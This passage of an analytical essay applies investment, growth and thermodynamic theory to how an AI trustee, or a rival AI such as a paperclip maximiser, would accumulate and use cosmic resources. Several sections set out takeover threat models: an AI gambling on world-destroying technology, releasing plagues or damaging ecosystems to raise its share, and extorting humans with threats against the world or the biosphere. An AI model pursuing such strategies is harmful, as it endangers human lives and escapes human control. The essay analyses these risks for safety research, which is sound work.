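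A goal that needs only limited resources can also make an agent bolder when the agent still falls short and has little time left. Breiman worked out the best chance of reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of bets. An agent that has to double its money within three bets on the 60% coin should start by staking half of it, then adjust its later stakes so that any two wins are enough. This succeeds 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for staking everything at once. The Kelly stake cannot succeed, because even three wins would multiply the agent's money by only 1.73.

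The coin example exaggerates these differences because it offers only one bet at a time. Suppose there are 100 such coins, all independent, and nobody can borrow. The linear agent still stakes everything and doesn't care how it spreads the money. The Kelly investor and the agent with η = 2 both put about 1% on each coin and keep back a tiny amount in case all 100 lose, which is very unlikely. All three could therefore follow almost the same plan, and their wealth would grow by nearly 20% a round. Where a trustee can spread its money over many small, unrelated projects, such as power stations in different countries, its principals' attitude to risk may hardly matter.

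The goal matters most when everything depends on one event, as when a trust puts its whole fortune into a single technology.

### Reckless rivals

The extreme case is a gamble that risks destroying the world. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and one is that an agent indifferent to the world's destruction can use strategies that more cautious agents cannot copy. He regards this problem as minor.

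An AI could favour such a strategy without any unusual desire for destruction. Suppose an AI that holds 1% of all resources can double its share by rushing a dangerous technology that might destroy everything, including the AI. If it values resources linearly, it gains from the gamble as long as the chance of destruction is below 50%. Humans with the other 99% can gain at most one percentage point, so they should refuse any gamble with a risk above 1%. An AI that was indifferent between a ruined world and one in which it kept its 1% would accept any risk short of certain destruction.

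Taylor's copying argument fails here because it relies on the total in her game being fixed, so that no player can destroy it. Each of the 99 human groups could rush a dangerous project of its own. If each project had an independent 10% chance of destroying the world, the chance of the world surviving all 99 would be about 1 in 34,000.

Such cases should still be uncommon, because nearly any goal for the long-run future requires the world to survive. Even a paperclip maximiser would end up with no paperclips if it destroyed the world. An AI that can mostly achieve its goal with few resources has even more reason to avoid that risk. If its 1% of resources already achieves 90% of its goal and doubling that share would achieve 95%, it should reject any attempt to double it that carries more than about a 5% risk of losing everything. The other parties, who hold 99% of the resources and would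 also lose everything, have strong reason to look for reckless projects and stop them.

If the humans fail to stop an AI's gamble, most of their expected loss comes from the risk of destruction rather than from lost influence. When that risk is 10%, they lose 9.9 percentage points of everything in expectation from the risk itself, and only 0.9 from the AI's larger share.

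## How do time horizon and impatience change the best plan?

The portfolio turnpike, in which long-term investors with different minimum needs behave alike for most of the investment period, is named after an older theorem about whole economies. Paul Samuelson conjectured that theorem in 1949, and he, Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow published it in 1958. The older theorem is the closest formal match to goal-neutral accumulation. Given enough time, the best way to build up any final mix of goods is to hold the fastest-growing mix for most of that time.

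### The growth turnpike

Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow compared economic growth to a road journey. A driver going far should join the motorway even if it adds a few miles at each end, but on a short trip the minor roads may be quicker.

Suppose an owner has E power stations and C chip factories. They wear out within a year, but together they produce 2.2·√(E·C) units of new equipment, which the owner can divide between the two kinds in any proportion. A stock split evenly grows by 10% a year, one split 60:40 grows by 7.8%, and one split 80:20 shrinks by 12%. The owner starts with 160 power stations and 40 chip factories and has 20 years to build the largest possible stock in some final mix.

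| Final mix wanted (power stations to chip factories) | Final stock if the owner adopts that mix from the first year | Final stock if the owner splits evenly until the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1,076 | 1,076 |
| 60:40 | 730 | 1,076 |
| 80:20 | 16 | 1,076 |
| 100:0 | 0 | 1,076 |

All four owners should divide their new equipment evenly the first 19 times and choose their own mix only the 20th time. A trustee who learned the final mix only in the last year would lose nothing.

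Real equipment is harder to convert, so joining and leaving the turnpike takes longer. The general theorem limits how many years the best plan spends away from the turnpike, and in the version Roy Radner proved in 1961, this limit doesn't grow with the length of the plan. He valued every stock at the prices that go with the fastest balanced growth. No plan can make this value grow faster than the turnpike rate, and in each year that a plan strays too far from the turnpike mix, its growth falls short of that rate by at least a fixed percentage.

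Suppose the shortfall is at least 2% for each year off the turnpike, and an owner who moved straight onto the turnpike and left it at the end would lose half of their wealth in the two conversions. A plan that spent 35 years off the turnpike would lose more than half, because 0.98^35 is about 0.49. The best plan therefore spends at most 34 years off it, whether the plan lasts a century or ten thousand years. A trustee with undecided principals would take a one-time loss rather than have a lower growth rate.

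Economists now use "turnpike" for several results. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, describe how Lionel McKenzie sorted them into early, middle and late turnpikes. Samuelson's result is the middle turnpike, which describes the long central stretch of a plan with given starting and final stocks. In the late turnpike, the paths of owners with different starting stocks converge in the distant future. In the early turnpike, owners start with the same stocks but want different final ones, and their paths stay close together in the early years. The early turnpike best fits the paperclip maximiser and the human trust that start with equal fortunes.

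Khan and Piazza prove a "middle turnpike" result for forests. Given a long enough period, a planner should spend most of it with the forest close to a particular mix of tree ages, called the turnpike, even if they must eventually hand back the forest exactly as they found it. If trees yield the most timber per year of growth when foresters cut them at age 40, the turnpike is a forest with equal areas of every age up to 40. Khan and Piazza take this as reassurance that a planner who changes the forest in the meantime is not betraying the generations who will receive it.

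In its original form, the theorem assumes that:

- owners reinvest everything until the end date, and workers' food and housing count only as inputs to production
- producers can make more of every useful good, so nothing like land or ore holds growth back
- doubling every input doubles every output, and methods of production never change
- only one mix grows fastest, and plans that stay away from it fall measurably behind
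- owners know the end date, the final mix and the output of every process in advance.

Later work relaxed the assumption of unchanging methods. Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) let production possibilities vary over time and found that, under some conditions, the relative prices associated with different efficient paths converge. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) proved turnpike theorems for a changing economy without relying on a path of balanced growth, though it still assumed no uncertainty. Good plans can therefore approach one another even while technology keeps changing the best mix.

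The theorem covers only owners who want different goods at the end but agree on when the end will come and spend nothing on themselves before then.

### Deadlines and discount rates

The nearer the deadline, the less time owners with different goals can spend following the same plan. Suppose it takes ten years to turn a fund's power stations and chip factories into hospitals. A trust that wants the hospitals in 12 years can follow the maximiser's plan for only two years, while one that wants them in a century can follow it for 90. The HET Website's *Optimal Growth* shows in a diagram that the further away the end date is, the more the best path resembles that of an owner with no end date.

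An owner who spends along the way also has to decide how much to save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked this question about a whole nation. The rule that carries his name compares spending one more unit this year with investing it until next year. Let c₀ and c₁ be spending in the two years, u′(c) the value of one more unit of spending, r the annual return on capital, and δ the discount rate, the rate at which an owner values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. On the best plan the two uses of the unit are worth the same:

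u′(c₀) = (1 + r) · u′(c₁)/(1 + δ).

Suppose u′(c) falls in proportion to 1/c^η, where η is the relative risk aversion of the previous section and here measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. For small rates, the condition becomes approximately

r = δ + ηg, or g = (r − δ)/η,

where g is the annual growth rate of the owner's spending. An owner who lives entirely on investments with a steady return should let their wealth grow at the same rate g and spend the rest of the return. The table assumes a return of 5% and a starting fortune of 100.

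| Discount rate δ | η | Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth | Fortune after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 4% | 5,050 |
| 3% | 1 | 3% | 2% | 724 |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 0% | 100 |
| 7% | 1 | 7% | −2% | 13 |
| 1% | 2 | 3% | 2% | 724 |

Fisher's separation theorem covers which projects these owners choose, but not how much they save. A trustee can postpone deciding what the money is for, but it has to decide every year how much to pay out.

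A compromise between patient and impatient principals can serve both badly. Suppose a trustee knows that its principals have η = 1 but not whether they discount the future at 1% or 5%. If it pays out 2% of the fund each year, either kind of principal does about as well as it would with 73% of the money and its own best plan. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 5%, the best compromise is to pay out about 0.4% a year, and the equivalent share falls to only 20%. Here the trustee would do better to split the fund in half at the start, as it could when it did not know its principals' attitude to risk.

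Discounting also weakens the turnpike theorem. Suppose an owner loses 1 unit of value a year by staying off the turnpike and would have to give up 30 units to join it. Without discounting, the owner recovers those 30 units after 30 years. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1 unit a year forever is equivalent to losing only 20 today, which is less than the 30 given up by joining, so the owner should never join. This is why many turnpike theorems that allow discounting require the rate to be low. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio showed in the 1980s that the best path can even be chaotic when discounting is heavy enough.

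### The most patient household

If people differ in patience, their wealth diverges. Ramsey conjectured that the most patient would eventually own all the capital, and Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this in a formal model.

Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% and another at 4%. While capital is scarce and returns more than 4%, both households want their spending to grow. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less and the return falls. Under the Ramsey rule, when the return is 3%, the patient household's best plan is still to raise its spending over time, but the impatient one's is to spend more than its income now, run down its capital and spend less later. In the long run the return settles at 2%, the patient household holds all the capital, and the impatient one lives on its wages.

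The result requires households to live for ever, or to care about their descendants as much as themselves. Each household must discount at a constant rate, and the value of spending in one year must not depend on spending in other years. Becker also rules out borrowing against future wages, which would let impatient households spend those wages in advance too.

Other assumptions allow less patient households to keep some capital. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey (1984) studied people who become more impatient as they consume more, which stops the thrifty from saving without limit. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who arrive with no capital and whose welfare existing households ignore. Depending on the conditions, their model economy settles into a state where either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey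 expected, or others hold some too.

In Becker's model, impatient households still earn wages. If AI systems did nearly all the work, those wages might be worth little, and the most patient owner could end up with nearly all income as well as all capital. The model allows that owner to be either an AI or an equally patient human trust.

### An AI that spends nothing on the present

One possible failure on Christiano's list is that humans care about things other than the long-run future. They want to eat well and travel this year, while a paperclip maximiser may be willing to wait a billion years. Suppose an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to the long-run future, and humans devote a tenth of their 99%, which is 9.9% of the total. The AI then supplies about 9% of the resources devoted to the long-run future.

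Christiano's simplest approximation counts only the part of each actor's preferences that concerns the long term. On this view, caring more about the future may give the AI a one-time advantage, but it doesn't change the basic dynamics. Whether that is right depends on when humans spend the other nine tenths of their wealth. If they put a tenth into a trust today and never touch it, the trust can grow as fast as the AI's holdings. If they keep all their wealth invested and spend part of the return every year, their wealth grows more slowly than the AI's. The table assumes that the AI's holdings and the untouched trust grow by 5% a year, and the fund humans draw on grows by 3%.

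| Years from now | AI's share if humans set aside a tenth once | AI's share if humans spend part of the return every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| 200 | 9.2% | 32% |
| 300 | 9.2% | 76% |

For the first 120 years, the humans who spend gradually are ahead because they still have most of their capital. After that, they fall behind the humans who set up the trust. "One-time advantage" therefore describes people who protect their long-term savings from their own later spending, not people who discount the future at a constant rate and decide again each year.

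Christiano adds that a majority could take back the advantage, for example by taxing savers. A 40% tax on the AI's returns would cut its growth from 5% to 3%, so its share would stay at 1%. Humans would have to impose the tax while they still had the power to enforce it, and be able to find the AI's wealth. A tax on all savers would also slow any human trust trying to keep up with the AI, unless the trust were exempt.

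Wei Dai called Christiano's treatment "too glib" because long-term preferences may in some sense be the right ones. If people would conclude after long reflection that they should have given the future much more weight, even a one-time advantage for the AI could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

The size of that loss depends on what the savings were for. If actors divide distant galaxies in proportion to their influence, and a short delay in settling them makes little difference, humans who save only a tenth as much as they could have get 91% of those galaxies instead of 99%. But if what humans can achieve is proportional to the amount they save, they achieve only a tenth as much.

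Christiano replied that he too worries about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to "mess it up". He wants an AI to serve the preferences its users would have on reflection, not just the ones they state. He also calls these preferences short-term, partly because they concern the near future. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found this confusing because it seemed to imply that the AI should assume people prefer candy and junk food.

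The dispute affects how much an AI should save. An AI that pays out whatever its users ask for each year will follow their present impatience, and may leave little for their future selves. An AI that saves more than they ask for is acting on a guess about what they will later endorse. If that guess is uncertain, saving has the advantage of leaving the choice open, since spending can't be undone, but it doesn't help people who need the money now and die before they receive it.

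### Saving for purposes chosen later

Some philanthropists have chosen to be patient. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) studies how donors should divide their money between present projects and investments to fund later ones.

The Ramsey rule gives one reason to wait. If most people discount the future at 2% a year, their incomes grow by 2% a year, and η is 1.5 (the value of extra money falls by about 1.5% for each 1% rise in income), the market return should be 2% + 1.5 × 2%, or 5%. A donor who doesn't discount the future can invest at this 5%, while each unit of money does only 3% less good each year as recipients grow richer. A gift invested for a century therefore does (1.05/1.03)^100, or about 6.8, times as much good as it would today. This gain comes entirely from other people's impatience, so it would disappear if everyone were as patient as the donor.

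Waiting also lets donors draw on what people learn in the meantime, as Trammell says in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He thinks that this knowledge and the larger fund outweigh the risks, which include financial losses and changes in society's values.

Undecided principals may benefit more from what they learn while waiting than from investment returns. Suppose they must choose between two projects and will eventually endorse only one, with the other worth nothing to them. If they think each project is equally likely to be the one they endorse, and expect to know which within 20 years, waiting until then doubles the expected value of the fund before counting any returns.

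Donors whose final goals differ only in timing may do opposite things with their money. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models several donors who pay for a shared good, such as a park, and differ only in their discount rates. In the simplest cases, the less patient donors spend all their money early on, while the more patient ones save all of theirs for later. The less patient donors also gain an advantage by moving first, because if they spend their money on the early years, the patient donors will still pay for the later ones.

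The case for waiting is weaker when the chance to do good may not last. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that no simple model or empirical finding describes how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. If the cheapest chance to prevent a catastrophe falls within the next decade, even a perfectly patient trustee should spend heavily now. A paperclip maximiser that expected the same catastrophe would have the same reason to spend.

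## Are energy and matter a common currency for all goals?

A trustee can hold money for principals who have not yet decided what they want, as long as somebody will later sell it to them. An owner of most of a galaxy would have almost nobody to buy from, so it would have to make things from the matter and free energy it had stored. If every goal required both resources, and the owner could convert one into the other at the same rate whatever the goal, a stock of them would be as useful to the principals as money.

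### Free energy and entropy

A cup of hot water and a cup of cold water can drive a small engine while heat flows from one to the other. Once both are lukewarm, nearly all the energy is still in the water, but the engine stops because the free energy has run out.

Entropy measures how far this levelling has gone. It is roughly how many more bits of information someone who knew only the water's temperature and volume would need to specify the state of every molecule. Total entropy never falls, and two lukewarm cups have more entropy than a hot one and a cold one.

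Computers use up free energy when they discard information, factories when they refine ore, and rockets when they accelerate, and defence needs all three. *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019) gives a short proof that more fuel always widens the range of possible actions, because every action consists of movements and movements use energy. The proof is loose, since some movements release energy, but the conclusion is plausible. The paper then treats fuel and matter as the same thing, provided that a perfect reactor can burn any matter and any fuel can become building material. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) similarly suggests that extremely advanced technology could merge an economy's many resource limits into a single limit on energy, with everything else priced in units of energy.

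Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an agent needs resources whether it values certain states of the world or actions. It needs them to produce states such as happy minds or stored knowledge. It also needs them to act, because any action with a noticeable effect changes some information, which takes resources.

The energy a kilogram of matter yields depends on the method. Converting all of its mass would yield 9 × 10^16 joules, but a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg says that matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole could release up to about 40% of its mass as energy, which is almost 600 times as much. Any matter would work, so a kilogram of old cars is worth as much as a kilogram of hydrogen to an owner who wants only energy,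 though an owner who wants iron would prefer the cars.

### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to reset it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by one bit, and the entropy of something else has to rise by at least as much. If the surroundings at temperature T take it up, they must absorb heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961.

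| Surroundings | Temperature | Least energy per erased bit |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J |
| Space today | about 3 K | 2.9 × 10^-23 J |
| Space in about 270 billion years | 10^-8 K | 9.6 × 10^-32 J |
| Space in about a trillion years | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | 2.6 × 10^-53 J |

Computers can avoid most erasures. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that can be run backwards. It saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps to return the rest of its memory to its starting state. An ordinary computer that discards one bit at each of a trillion steps uses at least 2.9 × 10^-9 joules at 300 K. For a reversible computer that leaves only a 1,000-bit answer, the minimum is a billionth of that, and it uses this energy only when somebody erases the answer.

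Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit even in a reversible computer, and correcting the error uses free energy because its record must be erased. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) adds a friction-like loss, which falls as each step takes longer. If errors occur at a constant rate, a step of length t loses a/t of free energy to friction and bt to error correction. The total is lowest at t = √(a/b), so a computer short of free energy should run slowly, but no slower than that.

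An owner who wants results quickly would build different computers from one who can wait. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) assumes a limit on how much power and heat can cross each square metre of a computer's surface. Under this limit, the speed of an ordinary computer grows with its surface area A, and the speed of a reversible one grows with √(AV), where V is its volume. Doubling the radius of a spherical computer makes an ordinary one 4 times as fast and a reversible one about 5.7 times as fast, but takes 8 times as much matter. Many small computers are therefore faster in total than one large one of the same total mass, but this matters only to an owner who cares about speed.

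The best design for collecting energy may depend less on the goal. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and catches its light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) suggests that spheres for computing might work best if they are larger and cooler than other kinds, though with strongly diminishing returns. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) instead finds that a very small, hot sphere is generally the best use of a given mass, both for computing and for work that leaves the sphere, such as radio transmission. If the later paper is right, a trustee could build the same collectors for either purpose.

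### The case for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that astronomers see no aliens because the aliens may be aestivating, or sleeping through the warm season, until the universe is colder and erasing a bit takes less energy. Radiation left over from the early universe keeps empty space at about 2.7 K, and it cools as the universe expands. In about a trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10^-30 K, set by the accelerating expansion. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy, could then erase about 100 times as many bits as the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

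Sleeping civilisations have a reason to wake up because space has a minimum temperature. If space cooled for ever, they would always gain by waiting another year, and they would never compute anything. The minimum temperature also makes the total amount of computing finite, and the expansion of the universe limits how much energy anyone can collect. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) estimates that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power every 18 to 24 months for more than about 600 years.

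In practice, the gain from waiting would be far below 10^30, because computing warms the computer. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light years in radius, that uses up the mass of its stars before their protons decay in 10^33 years. It would run at about 7.6 millionths of a kelvin and perform about 10^90 erasures. (The paper prints 10^80, which is inconsistent with its figures for power and temperature.) This is about 360,000 times as many erasures as the same energy would allow at 2.7 K. To get the full factor of 10^30, the civilisation would have to pause for more than 10^17 years after every erasure.

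Waiting is also a poor investment by ordinary standards. A 10^30-fold gain over a trillion years is about 7 billionths of one per cent a year. Almost any project that increases the stock of resources has a higher return, so the owner should expand first and wait afterwards, as Sandberg and colleagues propose. A yearly risk of about 1 in 14 billion of losing the whole store, or a discount rate of the same size, would cancel the gain. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to face very little risk, and point out that a civilisation that slept through the wait would not experience any delay.

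### The reply from thermodynamics

Bennett and colleagues think this argument confuses energy with free energy. They summarise it before answering it, and Sandberg confirmed that their summary was fair. The argument assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. In Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, Sandberg says that civilisations should wait "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that ordinary matter is such a sink, because most of it still holds far less entropy than it could.

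A system's negentropy is the difference between its entropy and the most entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. An owner who uses negentropy this way keeps all the energy as heat, and can still use that heat when space is colder.

Their formula for the later stage makes it possible to compare plans. A block that takes C joules to warm by one degree, at temperature T_R, can power at most

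C/(k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures if the waste heat goes into space at temperature T. Suppose an owner has two such blocks with perfect insulation, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and space will cool from 3 K to 1 K. The table gives the number of erasures in units of C/(k ln 2).

| Plan | Erasures now | Erasures when space is at 1 K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until space has cooled | 0 | 487.4 | 487.4 |
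| Run an engine between the blocks now, then wait | 0.4 | 487.0 | 487.4 |
| Release the heat into space now | 156.3 | 1.8 | 158.1 |

In the second plan, the engine powers the erasing and the entropy stays in the blocks, which both end up at 250 K. The owner loses nothing by starting early. Robin Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal". He thinks aliens might want to run their computers slowly but should start as soon as possible, and that they would have to stay active anyway to watch for attacks.

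The third plan is the wasteful one, because the heat escapes into space while space is still relatively warm. In this example, almost all of the best total also comes from the later, colder period. The reply therefore removes the reason to stay idle, but an owner that cares about the total should still keep its heat.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting is worthwhile once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. They add that the civilisation could delay even that stage by building large insulated containers, empty except for trapped background radiation, and using them as extra cold bodies. It could later recover the heat it put into them, unlike heat released into open space. Even cold, inert matter would be useful for the walls, so they see the cooling of space as a further reason to take control of as much matter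 as possible.

The reply is convincing on the thermodynamics. It is less clear that anyone could act on it, because it relies on insulation that lasts for aeons and engines that waste nothing. Bennett and colleagues leave open the limits of insulation, the slow exchange of heat in a very cold universe and the effects of the finite size of atoms. Unburned hydrogen is easier to keep than heat, since it can be as cold as its surroundings and still hold its nuclear energy. An owner with imperfect insulation would therefore still have a practical reason to leave most of its fuel unburned until needed.

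### Burn the stars, dismantle them or wait?

Four goals show how far the best use of a star can vary.

| Goal | What limits it | What to do with stars |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as possible, at any time | Negentropy | Dismantle them, store the fuel and do most of the computing late |
| As much iron as possible | The number of protons and neutrons | Dismantle them and fuse the gas into iron |
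| As many human lives as possible, soon | Power available now | Let them burn and collect the light |
| Good lives for ten billion people for a billion years | Safety | Use one and leave nearly all the rest alone |

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg and colleagues say that letting the stars shine hardly matters for the computing goal, because stars lose so little of their mass. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper objects that the loss is still enormous. The Sun will lose 0.07% of its mass, which is more than 200 Earths, and by the paper's estimate the mass of one Earth could eventually power more bit erasures than the observable universe could today. An agent whose goal always benefits from more resources should therefore capture the starlight or extinguish the star, if doing so uses less energy than it saves. The case is stronger if fusion remains the best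 energy source anyone finds. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass, so a star that shines for its whole life wastes about a tenth of the energy a fusion reactor could have extracted from it.

A paperclip maximiser gets its energy almost as a by-product of making iron, because fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into iron yields about 0.99 kilograms of iron and releases about 8 × 10^14 joules. It gains no iron by waiting for a colder universe. It does have a reason to act quickly, because about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes and can't be recovered as iron. An agent that wants computation could still draw energy from those black holes. An agent that wanted hydrogen for its own sake would have to extinguish the stars immediately, because they fuse hydrogen into heavier elements.

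Sandberg and colleagues see a similar split over colliding galaxies. Dark matter makes up more than 95% of a galaxy's mass, and collisions scatter some of it. They conclude that steering galaxies apart is worthwhile only for an owner who can use dark matter as fuel, because steering would use up at least 3.5% of a galaxy's mass, which is most of its ordinary matter. That figure looks too high, because by their own rocket equation, changing a galaxy's speed by 250 kilometres a second with an exhaust at the speed of light takes less than 0.1% of its mass, or about 2% of its ordinary matter. Steering might therefore also be worthwhile for an owner who needs ordinary matter.

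Low temperatures do little for an agent that wants many human lives soon, because people have to stay warm and need energy for food more than for erasing bits. At 10 kilowatts each, the Sun's present output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts could support about 4 × 10^22 people. Black holes would yield more power, but probably not soon. If this agent discounts the future at 1% a year, even a 10^30-fold gain would be worth waiting only about 7,000 years for.

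Ten billion people using the same 10 kilowatts each would need about 3 × 10^30 joules over a billion years, which the Sun gives off in less than two and a half hours. Further stars are useful to someone with this goal only as insurance. Sandberg and colleagues warn that a civilisation content to stay at home takes a risk if more expansive ones are around. In the forum discussion, another commenter argues that goals with sharply diminishing returns should put certainty of survival first. The owner could then give large numbers of stars to civilisations that arrive later with little loss.

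### What a trustee could store

These goals require different uses of a star, but the same store of matter would serve three of the four. Hydrogen suits those three best because it leaves the most options available. Fusing it into iron releases energy, and turning the iron back into hydrogen would take at least as much energy as the fusion released. Matter that falls into a black hole can't be recovered. A trustee with patient but undecided principals should therefore collect hydrogen gas and delay fusing it or dropping it into a black hole, except for what the trustee needs for its own work.

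Bennett and colleagues say that their argument is not specific to computation. Someone who wanted to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art would lose free energy to friction, as a computer loses it to errors, and would have the same reasons for or against waiting. Free energy is therefore a common currency for goals of this kind.

Principals who want many lives soon would lose by this plan, but the trustee could compensate them by giving them every star they can reach. If they care only about the next thousand years, those are the stars within a thousand light years, roughly ten million in a galaxy of at least a hundred billion. The patient principals would lose about 0.01% of the galaxy. The choice is harder in the early years, when a collector that powers homes cannot also power the factory that builds more collectors.

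Guarding the store suits all four goals. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving machines to guard it, with backup copies, and cite a result that slowly adding copies can give a system some chance of lasting forever. They add that an owner could make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy its own resources. This would deter a rival that wanted to take the store, but not one that only wanted to stop the owner from using it.

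Free energy and matter are not enough to achieve every goal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg says that swapping the atoms of the *Mona Lisa* for others would probably make it less valuable, because it would no longer be the original. Owners who care about originals cannot let their trustee treat all atoms of the same element as interchangeable.

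## What if a goal requires keeping something irreplaceable, such as Earth's biosphere?

A trustee could move the *Mona Lisa* before melting down the museum, but Earth's biosphere is harder to move. Earth is 6 × 10^24 kilograms of rock and iron close to a star, and an owner who counted only matter and free energy would make the most of it by taking it apart. The indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does this. If a trustee did the same while its principals were still undecided about what they wanted, it could destroy things they later wished it had kept, such as wild forests, whales or the town they grew up in.

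### Plagues, blackouts and threats

Christiano lists human fragility as one way his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. An AI that wants paperclips can gain by releasing a plague or damaging ecosystems, because it needs neither healthy people nor living soil. If humans hold 99% of all resources, and a plague destroys half of what they hold but only a tenth of what the AI holds, the AI's share rises from 1% to 1.8%. The distant stars that both sides want are undamaged, so the larger share is a net gain for the AI. Humans can't copy this strategy, because a plague would infect them and not the AI.

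Christiano also points out that machines rely on fragile infrastructure. A general collapse would damage the chip factories, power grids and cooling that an AI needs, and humans could also attack them directly. A blackout that wiped out nine tenths of the AI's holdings and a tenth of the humans' would cut the AI's share to about 0.1%. Fragility may therefore hurt both sides' influence. But dead people and extinct species cannot be brought back, unlike a data centre, which the AI can rebuild exactly as it was.

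In his case about threats, nothing has to be destroyed. Agents with 1% of all resources threaten to destroy the world unless the holders of the other 99% agree to a 50-50 split. The majority holders cannot copy this strategy, because they would be risking 99% to gain at most 1%. If they care only about their expected share, they should give in once they think the threat is more than 49.5% likely to be genuine, because refusing is then worth less than the 50% on offer.

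An irreplaceable thing is easier for a blackmailer to threaten than the whole world. If humans value the biosphere as much as a tenth of everything else, a rival that could poison it without risking its own destruction might demand nearly that much to spare it. A paperclip maximiser is not open to comparable blackmail, since any lump of iron can replace any other. An AI acting as trustee for people who might love the biosphere therefore has to protect it from rivals as well as leave it intact.

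### What Earth is worth as raw material

Seen from the Sun, a planet of radius R at distance d covers a fraction of the sky equal to

πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)².

Earth's radius R is 6.4 × 10^6 metres and its distance d from the Sun is 1.5 × 10^11 metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. An owner who surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for Earth would therefore lose less than one part in two billion of the light. Earth's share of the matter is larger, at about 3 × 10^-6 of the Sun's mass, but this is only 3 × 10^-17 of the mass of a hundred billion such stars.

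Keeping the Sun shining leaves more matter unused than keeping the planet does. Jessica Taylor notes in *On Eating the Sun* that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and owners who want computation or iron would rather dismantle it. One commenter on the piece is baffled by how casually people discuss this, and expects most people to want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies.

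An AI could preserve Earth's biosphere and still use almost all of the Sun's mass for other goals. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which a perfectly efficient fusion lamp could supply by burning about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second. Running the lamp for a billion years would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. Anyone who wanted to keep the Sun itself would still object, but sparing it would mean forgoing only one of the galaxy's roughly hundred billion stars.

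### Why the bill may be large at first

These fractions describe a mature civilisation with a galaxy's resources. In the first years of rapid growth, nearly all industry is on Earth, and so is its waste heat. All the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the planet's surface to 100°C. Better technology cannot raise this limit, because it depends on total energy use.

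*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that a planet like Earth would probably become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year. Growth at that rate for 1,000 years multiplies energy use by about 21,000. An AI-run economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same multiple in a little over 14 years.

The power a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If the greenhouse effect doesn't change, one degree of warming requires waste heat equal to about 1.4% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or roughly 80 times humanity's present energy use. Boiling the oceans takes about 11,000 times present use. An owner willing to boil them could therefore build about 130 times as much industry on Earth as one who accepted only a degree of warming. That is a lead of about seven doublings, or less if the careful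 owner's industry keeps growing in space.

The length of this delay depends on how fast industry doubles. Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth livable for humans would slow development by "more like a month than a year". Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks keeping people alive would probably delay development by less than a month. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach.

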